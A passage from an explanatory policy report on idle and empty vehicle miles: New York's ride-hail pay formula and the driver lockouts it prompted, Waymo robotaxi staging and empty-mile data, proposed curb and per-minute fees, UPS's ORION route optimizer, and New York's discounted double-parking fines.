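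More recent data suggest a sudden reversal. Slee (2026), who tracks the city's figures every month, calculated that drivers spent 23.1 percent of their time waiting for a request in September 2026, down from 42 percent a year earlier. The share of time they spent driving to pickups rose from 9.8 to 16.4 percent. The number of drivers on the apps who never got a trip also fell sharply, but Slee warns that a change in reporting may have caused the shift in driver numbers at the start of 2026.

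The pickup formula offers a rough check. Trips rose 13.5 percent from a year earlier. If the average trip took about as long as before, these percentages mean that half as many drivers were idle at a typical moment. The formula then predicts that the average pickup would take 41 percent longer, while the figures imply that drivers spent about 34 percent more time on each one. The two results are close enough to suggest that at least some of the change was real, with fewer cars waiting and each driving farther to its next passenger.

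### New York's vehicle cap and pay formula

New York first tried to limit the number of cars with a 2018 law that stopped the city from issuing new for-hire vehicle licenses for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing, describes what followed in its *February 2025 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2025). The commission extended the pause in August 2019 and exempted electric cars, then removed that exemption in 2021. When it reopened applications for electric cars in October 2023, opponents sued, and a court ordered it to close them within weeks. Thousands of applications arrived in the final days.

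New York City had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in early 2026, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Passengers do not seem to have suffered much, since the average wait for an Uber or Lyft was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes since 2018. Trips were still increasing, so the remaining cars were probably busier.

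A cap limits the number of cars but not where they wait. It also makes existing licenses more valuable. Drivers without a license often rent a licensed car, and the commission estimates that a rented gasoline car costs its driver about $1.03 a mile, compared with $0.75 for one the driver owns. Drivers who rent therefore bear part of the cost of limiting traffic.

The pay formula, in force since February 2019, deals with idle time more directly. It sets a minimum payment for each trip:

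(miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of drivers' time on the apps that they spend carrying passengers. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, drivers are on the apps for two million hours and carry passengers for one million of those hours. The utilization rate is 50 percent, so the companies must pay drivers $40 for a trip that would otherwise pay $20. The companies therefore pay for waiting time even though drivers still earn by the trip.

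If the companies sign up too many drivers, the rate falls and every trip costs them more. The economists who evaluated the plan in 2018 expected the companies to respond mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. This would also have helped other road users, since fewer cars would have been waiting for work.

However, the city calculated one rate for the whole industry from the previous year's data instead of charging for each idle minute. If drivers had been busy at least 53 percent of the time, the companies could use a rate of 58 percent for the next year; otherwise they had to use the actual rate. A small change around 53 percent could therefore make a large difference to pay.

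For example, suppose drivers spend two million hours on the apps, 1.04 million of them with passengers, a rate of 52 percent. The companies must pay at least $38.46 for a trip worth $20 before the adjustment. If they keep drivers off the apps for 40,000 of the waiting hours, 2 percent of the total, the rate rises to 53.1 percent. They may then use 58 percent, which cuts the minimum payment for the same trip by about 10 percent, to $34.48.

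### Locking drivers out

The companies kept signing up new drivers but locked existing ones out of the apps when demand was low, first in 2019 and again in 2024, which kept idle hours off the record. A driver could finish a trip in the middle of a shift and be unable to log back in. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Preliminary Budget Hearing Testimony* (2025), the main purpose of these "lockouts" was to raise the utilization rate.

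The second round of lockouts began in May 2024, and some drivers said their wages had fallen by as much as 50 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Bloomberg's reporters collected reports from more than 800 drivers and interviewed 118 of them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. They found lockouts at almost every hour of every day, including hundreds near areas where passengers outnumbered drivers. Lockouts there would have made it harder to get a ride, and they are difficult to reconcile with the claim that the companies locked drivers out only when demand was low.

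Uber and Lyft blamed the pay rule for the lockouts. Uber spokesperson Josh Gold agreed that lockouts were "horrible", but both companies argued that they were necessary, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Lyft allegedly exploit loopholes to deny drivers fair wages*. Gold also said that New York drivers had taken home more money and made more trips on average (West Hawaii Today, 2024). An average can rise while many drivers lose income, and this one may leave out the hours drivers spend locked out.

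In a deal the city reached with the companies that summer, Uber agreed to phase out its lockouts by early September if Lyft kept its own drivers busy enough, according to City Limits. On September 4, Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that the lockouts were continuing. The drivers' union estimated the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 per driver each year (Brooklyn Eagle, 2024). The NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander, Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* put the potential loss to all drivers at more than $1 billion a year, a projection of how a higher utilization rate could affect future pay. Both the union and the comptroller were campaigning for a change in the rules.

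The city had designed the formula to shift the cost of idle time from drivers to companies, but the lockouts shifted it back to drivers. Drivers who rented their cars still owed rent while locked out. A lockout also didn't necessarily take a car off the road. A driver locked out in midtown Manhattan might park, circle, go home or open the other company's app. The commission was concerned that locked-out drivers would flood the rival app and push that company to start its own lockouts. There seem to be no figures on how many drivers went home, so the measured utilization rate could have improved without any benefit to traffic.

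The commission changed the rule in June 2025, effective August 1. Companies must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before denying access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must allow access for at least 16 hours, with exceptions such as misconduct or the city's limits on driving hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine. The commission also fixed the utilization rate for time at 53.3 percent and introduced a separate rate for distance of 68.5 percent. It calculated both using data from May 2023 to April 2024, the latest 12 months without lockouts.

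Drivers in New York still had no passenger for 46.7 percent of their time and 31.5 percent of their distance. The shares were almost the same in Toronto in 2025, where companies did not have to pay for idle time. This comparison gives no sign that New York's rules had a large effect, though the cities differ in too many ways for it to prove that the rules had none.

Fixing the rate removes most of the companies' incentive to lock drivers out, but also most of their incentive to limit idle time. A company that signs up another thousand drivers no longer faces an automatic increase in pay per trip the next year. The commission can still change the rate after a public process, so the companies might expect to pay for the added idle time eventually. In the meantime, they pay for an average amount of waiting, regardless of how long drivers actually wait.

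### Fees per trip

Since 2019, New York has also charged passengers $2.50 for a taxi trip and $2.75 for a ride-hail trip in Manhattan below 96th Street. Vignon and Yanchao Li compared trips and speeds inside and outside this area, before and after the surcharge began. NYU Tandon reported that trips fell by 11 percent but speeds stayed virtually the same. Other drivers may have taken some of the freed road space, through the induced demand described in the previous section.

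A fee per trip also does nothing to reduce waiting, because a driver who waits 40 minutes for a passenger owes the same as one who finds a passenger immediately. If the fee reduces trips but the same number of drivers stay on the road, they will spend more of their time without passengers. *Yellows and Ubers Deserve Their Own Congestion Pricing Policy Lane* (Komanoff, 2021) proposes charging Uber and Lyft for each minute their cars spend without a passenger in the congested zone, and notes that the city had already tried and failed to introduce such a charge.

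Since January 5, 2025, New York has had a congestion charge aimed at all traffic in Manhattan south of 60th Street. Drivers of private cars usually pay $9 a day to enter this zone at peak times. For-hire services pass on a separate charge to their passengers, adding $1.50 to each Uber or Lyft trip and $0.75 to each taxi trip that starts in, ends in or passes through the zone.

According to the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) from the MTA, the transit agency that receives the toll revenue, 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the tolled zone between January and October 2025 than a year earlier. Total driving there fell by 7.1 percent through September, and speeds rose by 4.6 percent. Buses, whose passengers had been delayed by other people's driving, were 2.3 percent faster.

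Other estimates of the effect on speed range from almost nothing to 15 percent. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) cites the higher figure from early research. Slides published by the Transportation Research Board in 2026 use the city's trip records to put the average speed of taxi and ride-hail trips entirely within the zone at 8.45 mph in 2024 and 8.50 mph in 2025.

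Part of the disagreement is about how fast traffic would have moved without congestion pricing. In *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, Komanoff calculated from similar records that speeds in the zone fell by an average of 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If that decline had continued, the average speed in 2025 would have been about 8.03 mph; the actual average was 6 percent higher. This is a plausible estimate of the benefit, but it assumes that traffic would have kept slowing at the same rate.

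*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati 2026) estimates a much larger fall in traffic, 40 to 45 percent, by comparing street counters in the zone with counters farther north in Manhattan. If some drivers avoided the toll by staying north of 60th Street, they would have added traffic to the comparison streets and exaggerated the estimated effect. The paper also finds 25 percent more traffic on East River bridges, which suggests that drivers changed their routes. The MTA's figure of 11 percent is a better guide to the zone as a whole because it counts vehicles entering the entire area.

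The charge did not reduce for-hire traffic in the same way. Total taxi and ride-hail trips in the zone rose 1.4 percent through September 2025, with taxi trips up 17 percent and Uber and Lyft trips down 4.5 percent. Much of that shift may have little to do with the charge, because Uber now forwards many requests to taxis, including more than 800,000 in Manhattan in the latest month for which the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission had data. The commission believes Uber and Lyft trips in Manhattan would probably have increased without this practice.

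The MTA's summary also reports that for-hire mileage fell 0.4 percent, but this figure covers only miles with paying passengers, so it doesn't show whether empty driving increased. Komanoff reports that taxis spent more time cruising for fares in 2025 and that more Ubers took up road space while waiting, although the combined number of trips had hardly changed.

Komanoff now proposes replacing the flat fees with 5 cents a minute for taxis and 10 cents for Ubers, and charging Ubers another 5 cents for every minute they spend in the zone without a passenger. A 40-minute wait would cost $2 on top of the ordinary charge. According to Komanoff's traffic model, the waiting fee alone would raise speeds in the zone by about one percentage point. The city could base this fee on the car's location instead of its status in the app, so it could still charge for drivers who are locked out of the app.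 Komanoff would also apply the fee to self-driving taxis, which can wait or circle for hours without costing a driver income.

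## Where robotaxis go between passengers

Waymo launched a full-time commercial driverless taxi service in San Francisco in August 2023. By September 2026 its robotaxis were completing about 51,000 rides a day in California. After a drop-off, a car with no new booking can park at the curb, go to a depot or keep driving, and each option imposes costs on different people.

### Curb, depot or another lap

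Parking a for-hire car while it waits for its next trip is called staging. Staging at a free curb space costs the company almost nothing, but residents and visitors lose the space, and cars that come and go at night can wake people up.

A company that keeps its robotaxis at a depot pays rent and has to drive the cars there and back. That driving adds to traffic, and people who live beside the depot hear the cars come and go. Residents of Santa Monica complained for more than a year about two lots on Broadway where Waymo charged and serviced cars around the clock. In July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the case goes to trial, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). The judge found that the noise, lights and traffic interfered with neighbors' enjoyment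 of their homes. Waymo could still offer rides at night with cars it had charged during the day.

If a robotaxi keeps driving between passengers, its company pays for the electricity and wear, but other road users lose time and people along the route get more traffic. The car has no driver who needs a rest, so the company's only reason to park it is to save on running costs.

Going to a depot can mean more driving than circling. Suppose a car has 18 minutes until its next booking and would otherwise circle at 10 mph, covering 3 miles. Driving to a lot half a mile away and back would take about a mile, but a depot 3 miles away could take 6. The company also has to guess how long the gap will be, and a request may arrive when the car is halfway to the depot.

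### Waymo's empty miles

Companies that carry passengers in self-driving cars in California report to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analyzed Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. Over that period, the cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 46.4 percent of them without a passenger.

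The robotaxis drove 64 percent of their miles empty in the first month. That share fell as the service grew, then leveled off at 43 to 45 percent from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip dropped from about 5.1 to just under 3. Human ride-hail drivers in Toronto and New York cover about a third of their distance without a passenger, though some estimates for human drivers elsewhere exceed 40 percent.

Cars also spent less time between passengers. Abdelhalim gives an average gap of 28.6 minutes for the whole period and about 18 minutes for the end of 2025. The whole-period average includes the later months, so the drop since the early days was larger than the difference between these figures. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the Commission's data, lists monthly totals that work out to about 37 minutes per trip in December 2023 and 19 in December 2025. That month, the cars drove about 9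 empty miles for every hour between trips. Traffic usually moves faster than that, so they were probably parked much of the time.

The share of miles driven empty then rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 percent in the third, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Rides fell by 3 percent, but total driving rose by 18 percent and miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent.

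| Quarter | Trips (millions) | Miles with no ride assigned (millions) | Miles to pickups (millions) | Miles with a passenger (millions) | Empty share | Empty miles per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 2.68 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 43.8% | 2.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.75 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 43.8% | 2.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.91 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.22 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 41.1% | 2.7 |
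| Q3 2026* | 4.08 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 47.9% | 3.9 |

*Mileage by type calculated from Hubbard's totals and percentages; the other rows come from the monthly figures on Platform Aeronaut.

The Commission's figures support both analyses. Platform Aeronaut's copy of them shows 13.63 million trips and 85.3 million miles from December 2023 to December 2025. Subtracting these from Abdelhalim's totals leaves plausible figures for the first four months of Abdelhalim's period. The copy also gives the same 41.1 percent for the second quarter of 2026. It ends in June, so it can't be used to check Hubbard's third-quarter numbers, but those are consistent with one another: 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles make up 52 percent of the 33.3 million miles driven.

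Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the jump. Waymo's fleet may have outgrown demand, which was weak in July and August. Waymo may have been positioning cars for its expansion across 18 counties, which the Commission approved in mid-August. Or the cars may have been poorly distributed while Waymo gradually restored freeway service after halting it for more than two months.

The monthly data cast some doubt on the freeway explanation. In June, when the freeway pause was in full effect, the empty share was 41.9 percent, only about a point higher than in April. A surplus of cars can't be the whole explanation either, because more idle cars in the same area should shorten the drive to each pickup, and that drive grew from about 1.0 mile per trip to 1.2. Cars spread over a larger area would better explain both the higher empty share and the longer pickup drives. If weak summer demand was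 the main cause, the share should have fallen in September, when weekly rides rose by about 24 percent.

Outsiders can't tell where the empty miles occur. Companies may claim confidentiality for data in their quarterly reports under General Order 66-D and submit a public version with individual cells redacted, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The Commission still lists Waymo's claims as "currently under review" for every quarter since spring 2022. Waymo redacts the number of trips in each census tract, for example, so residents can't use the reports to check whether their neighborhood gets an unusual number of cars. In a 2026 filing, Waymo voluntarily disclosed some data about stopped cars but kept its confidentiality claims over the quarterly reports.

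Tesla does not have to file these reports. It runs its California rides under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

### What happens without curb parking

Researchers at Ajou University, UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated a fleet of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. They compared days when the cars could wait at the curb with days when they could stop there only to pick up and drop off passengers. When the cars couldn't wait at the curb, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometers a day.

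Accounts conflict on how much staging reduced total distance. In *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, Hubbard (2026) introduces an interview about the study by saying that staging cut total distance by nearly 60 percent. In the interview, Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, instead describes 60 percent as the increase caused by a ban. If he is right, the fleet drove about 353,000 kilometers a day with staging, about 37 percent less than without it. Autofleet, which makes the simulation software, gives a difference consistent with Hyland's account, at just over 200,000 kilometers a day, whereas a 60 percent reduction would have been about 339,000.

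Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, writes in *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that staging cut empty miles by more than 60 percent. This is compatible with a 37 percent cut in total distance, since a ban doesn't change how far passengers ride. If the average ride is 4 kilometers, passenger trips total 272,000 kilometers a day with or without the ban, and empty driving falls from about 293,000 kilometers to 81,000, or by 72 percent.

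The size of the effect depends on what cars do when they can't use the curb. In the San Francisco simulation, the software sent them on short made-up trips around areas where it expected demand. Yan et al. simulated shared self-driving cars in the Minneapolis–St. Paul region and found that curb restrictions added only 8 percent to total distance. According to slides by Kockelman, the increase was small because cars that couldn't wait at busy curbs looked for space in 134 parking lots with room for 500 vehicles each, and stayed at the curb if the two nearest lots were full. San Francisco would struggle to provide that much off-street parking, so the effect of a real ban there could fall anywhere between the two estimates.

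A partial ban in San Francisco also had a small effect. When the researchers prohibited staging only in residential areas and at metered spaces, empty travel rose by 5.4 percent. A city could therefore keep robotaxis from parking outside people's homes without causing much extra driving, as long as it left them enough other places to wait.

Waymo proposed the study and helped design the experiments, though Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and did not rerun anything at the company's request. Hyland also says Waymo supplied no data beyond a rough fleet size, whereas Autofleet describes the analysis as based on Waymo data. Hyland admits that the direction of the result was fairly obvious in advance. The size of the result is more open to question. The model did not calculate how much the extra driving would slow other traffic.

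### Parked in Westchester, circling in Atlanta

Westchester is a residential neighborhood near Los Angeles International Airport, where residents already compete with travelers for free parking. In May 2026, Waymo cars started parking outside Chuck Hudson's house there, at times as late as 1 or 2 a.m. Hudson estimated that they came 6 to 12 times a day, with headlights shining through the windows and backup alerts audible in the bedroom. City councilmember Traci Park said the practice broke city law, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Another resident didn't seem to mind and said the cars were "usually in and out".

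Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gives riders faster service. Park said the company had agreed to stop doing this in Westchester, but later that summer Hudson told FOX 11 that the cars were now parking a few blocks away (*Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*).

Residents of Battleview Drive, a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, told WSB-TV in May 2026 that groups of empty Waymos had been circling there for a couple of weeks, mostly early in the morning. One neighbor counted about 50 between 6 and 7 a.m. and worried about children walking to the school bus. Someone put a child-safety sign in the road to keep the cars out, and eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around. The station's crew saw only one Waymo circling, later in the morning, with a person in the driver's seat.

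Empty Waymo vehicles circled an Atlanta cul-de-sac, and Waymo told ABC News that it had worked with its fleet partner to fix the routing (Bernabe, 2026, *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*). Nobody has shown that a lack of parking caused the circling, so the Atlanta case is not direct evidence of what a curb ban would do.

Keeping waiting cars from parking on a street can turn a parking problem into a traffic problem. Suppose 12 cars a day each wait 10 minutes outside a house, and the household complains. Together, the cars occupy one parking space for two hours. If they instead spend that time circling a half-mile loop at 10 mph, they will make a combined 40 trips past every house on the loop each day. This frees the parking space but adds traffic outside dozens of other homes. Sending the cars to a depot would spare all these households, but could cause the same complaints as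 in Santa Monica.

### Waymo's reply and the case for curb fees

The safe-streets group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College warned that robotaxis would add to traffic in New York. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that Waymo cars there would drive many more empty miles because parking is scarce. It recommends considering fees and requiring companies to release more data.

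In Waymo's reply, Fleisher objects that the report treats California as comparable to New York, where the next passenger is usually closer. Fleisher also argues that Waymo has a strong incentive to avoid empty driving because, unlike Uber or Lyft, it pays for every empty mile itself. According to Fleisher, Waymo already prefers off-street lots and stages at most one car per side of a block. Fleisher asks cities to set up permits for curbside staging.

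Robotaxi companies have a reason to limit empty miles because they pay to drive them, but they pay only their own costs. Suppose an empty mile costs Waymo 50 cents and costs other people 30 cents in delay and noise. Waymo will drive it if a faster pickup is worth more than 50 cents, but the mile is worthwhile for society only if the benefit exceeds 80 cents. Waymo's empty miles rose by more than a third in the third quarter of 2026, even though the company was paying its own costs for them.

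In *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo*, Kucera (2026), a transportation advocate, notes that San Francisco doesn't ban staging, so the simulation compared current practice with a rule that nobody had adopted. Kucera also asks whether Waymo intends to pay for the space and whether other people could still park there. The article proposes charging for staging, as the city already does for metered parking, and suggests that a modest fee would probably cost an operator less than driving around.

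The cost of circling limits how high the curb fee can go. If an empty mile costs 50 cents and the car would circle at 10 mph, circling costs the company $5 an hour. A curb fee of $3 an hour would pay the public for the space and still make parking cheaper than circling. At $8, the company would save money by circling, so the city would also need to charge for empty driving. Komanoff proposed a fee for Ubers in New York for every minute without a passenger. That fee would avoid this problem because a car would owe the same whether it was parked or moving. The city could then add a small curb fee where parking is scarce.

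Fleisher also claims that a staging space could bring local businesses 8 to 10 times as many potential customer visits as a space reserved for private cars. Kucera convincingly replies that a robotaxi waiting outside a shop may have dropped off its last passenger several blocks away, while the owner of a parked car might walk in.

### Fewer crashes

Safer driving benefits pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. In a post about 270 million miles of driving, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. In California, the cars had 201 collisions of any severity in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters of comparable data. Collisions per ride fell by about 29 percent, so the improvement isn't just due to more empty miles. *Waymo makes case for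 robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) describes company research that also finds the cars have a better safety record than human drivers.

Empty miles make the safety benefit of robotaxis smaller than a mile-for-mile comparison suggests. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis cause 1. By that comparison, a million robotaxi miles prevent 3 crashes. But if only 521,000 of those miles carry passengers, as in the third quarter, and the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, they would have driven only those 521,000 miles and caused about 2.1 crashes, so the robotaxis prevent about 1.1. If the robotaxis instead replace Ubers that run empty for a third of their distance, the Ubers would have driven about 780,000 miles and caused about 3.1 crashes, so the robotaxis prevent about 2.1.

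On these assumptions, robotaxis are still clearly safer, which could matter more to a neighborhood than losing a few parking spaces. Open Plans calls Waymo's early safety record encouraging but wants companies to compare it with the record of professional for-hire drivers, who crash less than the average motorist.

Fleisher presents empty miles as something cities accept in exchange for safety and other benefits. Kucera compares this framing to an ultimatum. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a car has to reach its next passenger. But although their safety record is a good reason to allow robotaxis, it is a weak reason to leave their empty miles unregulated, because the cars would be no less safe if they parked more and circled less.

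### Who can limit empty driving

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe to operate on public roads and may add requirements it considers necessary for safety, according to a 2026 bill analysis by the California Legislature. The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. It requires companies to report empty miles and waiting times but does not seem to limit either. When Waymo expanded in August 2026, its request to the Commission concerned an updated passenger safety plan and a new vehicle model, according to the Commission's letter on the decision (CPUC, 2026).

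The state has acted on robotaxi safety but has made no comparable intervention over the rise in empty miles. In November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide after two traffic incidents led California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

Cities have little power over robotaxis. A state bill that would have given them more stalled in committee, and its sponsors withdrew it, LAist reported in 2024. Kucera points out that San Francisco can't set the size of the fleet, its hours or where it drives. Cities control parking rules and meters, and can go to court over a noisy depot. They can therefore make it harder for robotaxis to park at the curb or in a lot, but they can't stop the cars from circling instead.

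The Commission already has the data it needs to regulate empty driving, including figures that Waymo withholds from the public. A cap on the empty share would be a poor method, because a company could comply by favoring longer rides. The average ride grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it had stayed at 3.93 miles, the same number of empty miles would have made the empty share about 50 percent instead of 47.9. A charge for each empty mile would avoid this problem, and the Commission could use the cars' locations to set a higher charge on crowded streets.

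## Parcel delivery: warehouse trucks and double-parked vans

When a parcel company drives fewer miles, it saves fuel and wages, and the people along its routes get less traffic. The company's interests conflict with theirs when a driver blocks a lane instead of looking for parking, or when trucks serve a warehouse next to homes. New York City fines delivery fleets for double parking but gives many of them a discount. The air quality agency for much of Southern California makes large warehouses offset their truck traffic or pay a fee.

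### Putting 150 stops in order

Planning parcel deliveries is an example of the vehicle routing problem. Given a set of stops and a fleet of vans, the planner decides which van serves each stop and in what order. Some stops have a time window, such as delivery before 10:30 a.m. The best plan has the lowest total cost, which comes mostly from miles driven and drivers' paid hours.

Even one van has too many possible routes to check one by one. With 150 stops, the number of routes has 263 digits. Companies therefore use methods that find a good route quickly without proving that it is the best.

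UPS calls its system ORION, short for On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe how they built it for the company's 55,000 US drivers, who typically make 140 to 160 stops a day. ORION leaves the assignment of parcels to vans to a separate process and chooses only the order of stops. In simplified form, it minimizes

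Σ C(i, j) · x(i, j) + Σ w · W(i) + Σ l(i) · L(i) + Σ d(i) · D(i)

Here x(i, j) is 1 if the driver goes straight from stop i to stop j and 0 otherwise, and C(i, j) is the cost of that trip in miles and driver time. W(i) is how long the driver waits at stop i after arriving early, and L(i) is how late the van is. D(i) measures how far the stop has moved from its usual place in the route. The factors w, l(i) and d(i) convert W(i), L(i) and D(i) into costs. If arriving late at one stop carries a $10 penalty and a detour to arrive on time costs $6, the program chooses the detour.

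The team added the last term after a first version changed the order of stops so much from day to day that drivers couldn't use it. Drivers who followed a regular pattern had learned, for example, to avoid a school at dismissal time. UPS wanted this regularity for efficiency, but it also benefited the students. The team restored much of it by penalizing large departures from each driver's usual route.

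Holland and colleagues also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make crashes more likely. This change to the optimizer's objective protects third parties, and UPS had its own reasons to adopt it, since a crash can injure its driver and wreck its van.

### What ORION saves

UPS estimates that ORION cuts its driving by 100 million miles and its fuel use by 10 million gallons a year. That is about 7 miles per driver per day, assuming 250 working days a year. The company spent $295 million to develop and introduce the system and puts its savings at $300 million to $400 million a year. In one published example, the route was 30 miles shorter, partly because the van visited two neighborhoods once each instead of twice, so it would have passed residents there less often.

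These are UPS's own figures. A company finance group with no stake in the project checked them, but no outside researcher seems to have compared similar depots with and without ORION. The reported cut of 100,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide is about what burning 10 million gallons of fuel produces, so it is not separate evidence.

Some of the savings could lead to more driving. Holland and colleagues report that ORION lets UPS sell deliveries within a chosen time window, which can send a van back to a street it has already visited. Cheaper delivery may also encourage people to order more. Still, UPS has a strong reason to cut miles. A UPS manager told Transport Topics that cutting one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year (*UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*). Few of the other optimizers in these cases align so well with the interests of people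 outside the company.

### Why drivers double-park

Most routing models leave out the time drivers spend looking for parking. *Does Parking Matter?* (Reed, Campbell and Thomas, 2021) cites studies in which delivery drivers searched for an average of 5.8 minutes per space in Seattle and 24 minutes in New York. Their model adds search time to driving and walking time. The longer the search takes, the more worthwhile it becomes to park once and serve several customers on foot.

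Parking less often can help other road users, because the van also circles less. But the model minimizes only the time needed to finish the route. A driver who double-parks doesn't have to search for a space, so if the model allowed double-parking, its solution would be to stop in the traffic lane outside every customer's door.

According to UPS figures reported by Holland and colleagues, one unproductive minute per driver per day costs the company $15 million a year, or about $1.09 a minute. At that rate, a 5.8-minute search costs about $6.30.

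If a double-parked van has a 4 percent chance of getting a ticket, the expected fine is $2.60 with a discounted fine of $65, or $4.60 with New York's full fine of $115. Either way, the company saves money by double-parking. It would break even if the chance of a ticket were about 10 percent with the discounted fine or 5.5 percent with the full one. If finding a legal space took 24 minutes, the chance would have to be 40 or 23 percent.

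The actual chance that a double-parked van gets a ticket is unknown because nobody counts how often vans double-park. In the year to June 2025, fleets with discounted fines received about 81,500 ordinary double-parking tickets on 70,527 enrolled vehicles, or a little over one per vehicle. A van that works in Manhattan every day probably gets many more than a plumber's truck in Staten Island.

### Delay behind the van

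In *A Data-Driven and Integrated Evaluation of Area-wide Impacts of Double Parking*, Gao, Ozbay and Marsico (2020) estimated how much double parking delays other people in part of Midtown Manhattan. They had no complete count of double-parked vehicles, so they estimated the number from tickets, complaints, tweets, street characteristics and field observations. They then added these vehicles to a traffic simulation of 24 intersections.

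Removing all double parking between 8 and 9 a.m. saved each vehicle an average of 77.5 seconds. On the worst streets, travel time fell by more than 20 percent. Double parking slowed traffic more on Eighth Avenue than on Sixth Avenue, even though Eighth had fewer double-parked vehicles, possibly because more of them were trucks, which stayed longer. The results are preliminary, and they include taxis and private cars, so they do not show how much of the delay parcel vans caused.

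The harm from a single stop depends on the street. If a van blocks a lane for 5 minutes on a street with 600 cars an hour, and each passing car loses 20 seconds, the drivers lose about 17 minutes in total, far more than the 5.8 minutes the van driver saves by not circling for parking. On a street with 60 cars an hour and a delay of 10 seconds each, the total loss is less than a minute. Double parking there could be better for everyone, because a circling van also gets in people's way.

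In New York City, a commercial vehicle outside Midtown may double-park for a quick delivery if there is no parking space or loading zone within 100 feet. In Midtown, double parking is illegal from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. except on Sundays. When a driver double-parks legally, no one is charged for the delay to traffic, and the van owes the same congestion charge however long it blocks a lane.

### New York's discounted fines

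Since 2004, New York has let delivery companies pay reduced fines if they give up the right to contest their tickets, which saves the city the cost of hearings. The city bases each discount on how often judges dismiss the same kind of ticket when other companies contest it. If judges dismiss 15 percent of tickets for a $100 violation, companies in the program pay $85.

The discount for double parking used to be much larger. In *Department of Finance Announces Changes to Stipulated Fine Program* (2022), the New York City Department of Finance announced it would raise the reduced fine from $35 to $65 because judges were upholding more tickets under a stricter rule on quick deliveries. The reduced fine later reached $80. *A ‘Fine’ Mess* (Streetsblog NYC, October 2024) reported that the city planned to lower it back to $65.

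Companies in the program were receiving more than 120,000 double-parking tickets a year when the city announced the 2022 fine increase, but received only about 57,000 in the year to June 2024. Higher fines may have discouraged some double parking, but the drop is weak evidence of deterrence because the police may also have written fewer tickets and the program's membership may have changed.

The city's latest full figures are in the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025. Nearly 2,000 companies in the program received 729,267 tickets of all kinds, with a face value of $67.9 million. The city reduced this by 22 percent, almost exactly the share that other commercial fleets had dismissed when they contested their tickets. For double parking outside the special Midtown rule, the two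 groups compare as follows:

| | Fleets with reduced fines | Other fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Double-parking tickets | 58,113 | 33,867 |
| Share of all their tickets | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Average owed per ticket | $73 | $79 |
| Average paid per ticket by September 2025 | $73 | $57 |

*Averages and shares calculated from the department's totals.*

Critics say the program encourages double parking. A consultant to trucking companies told Streetsblog that other fleets double-park less because they would have to prove in a hearing that they were making a quick delivery. Double parking accounts for a smaller share of the other fleets' tickets, which seems to support this, but the difference may only reflect the kind of work each group does. Speed-camera tickets also make up a quarter of the other fleets' total, which lowers the percentage that are for double parking.

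The city collected more per ticket from fleets in the program than from other fleets. Program fleets owed slightly less per ticket, but other fleets left many tickets unpaid. Abolishing the program might therefore not make double parking more expensive.

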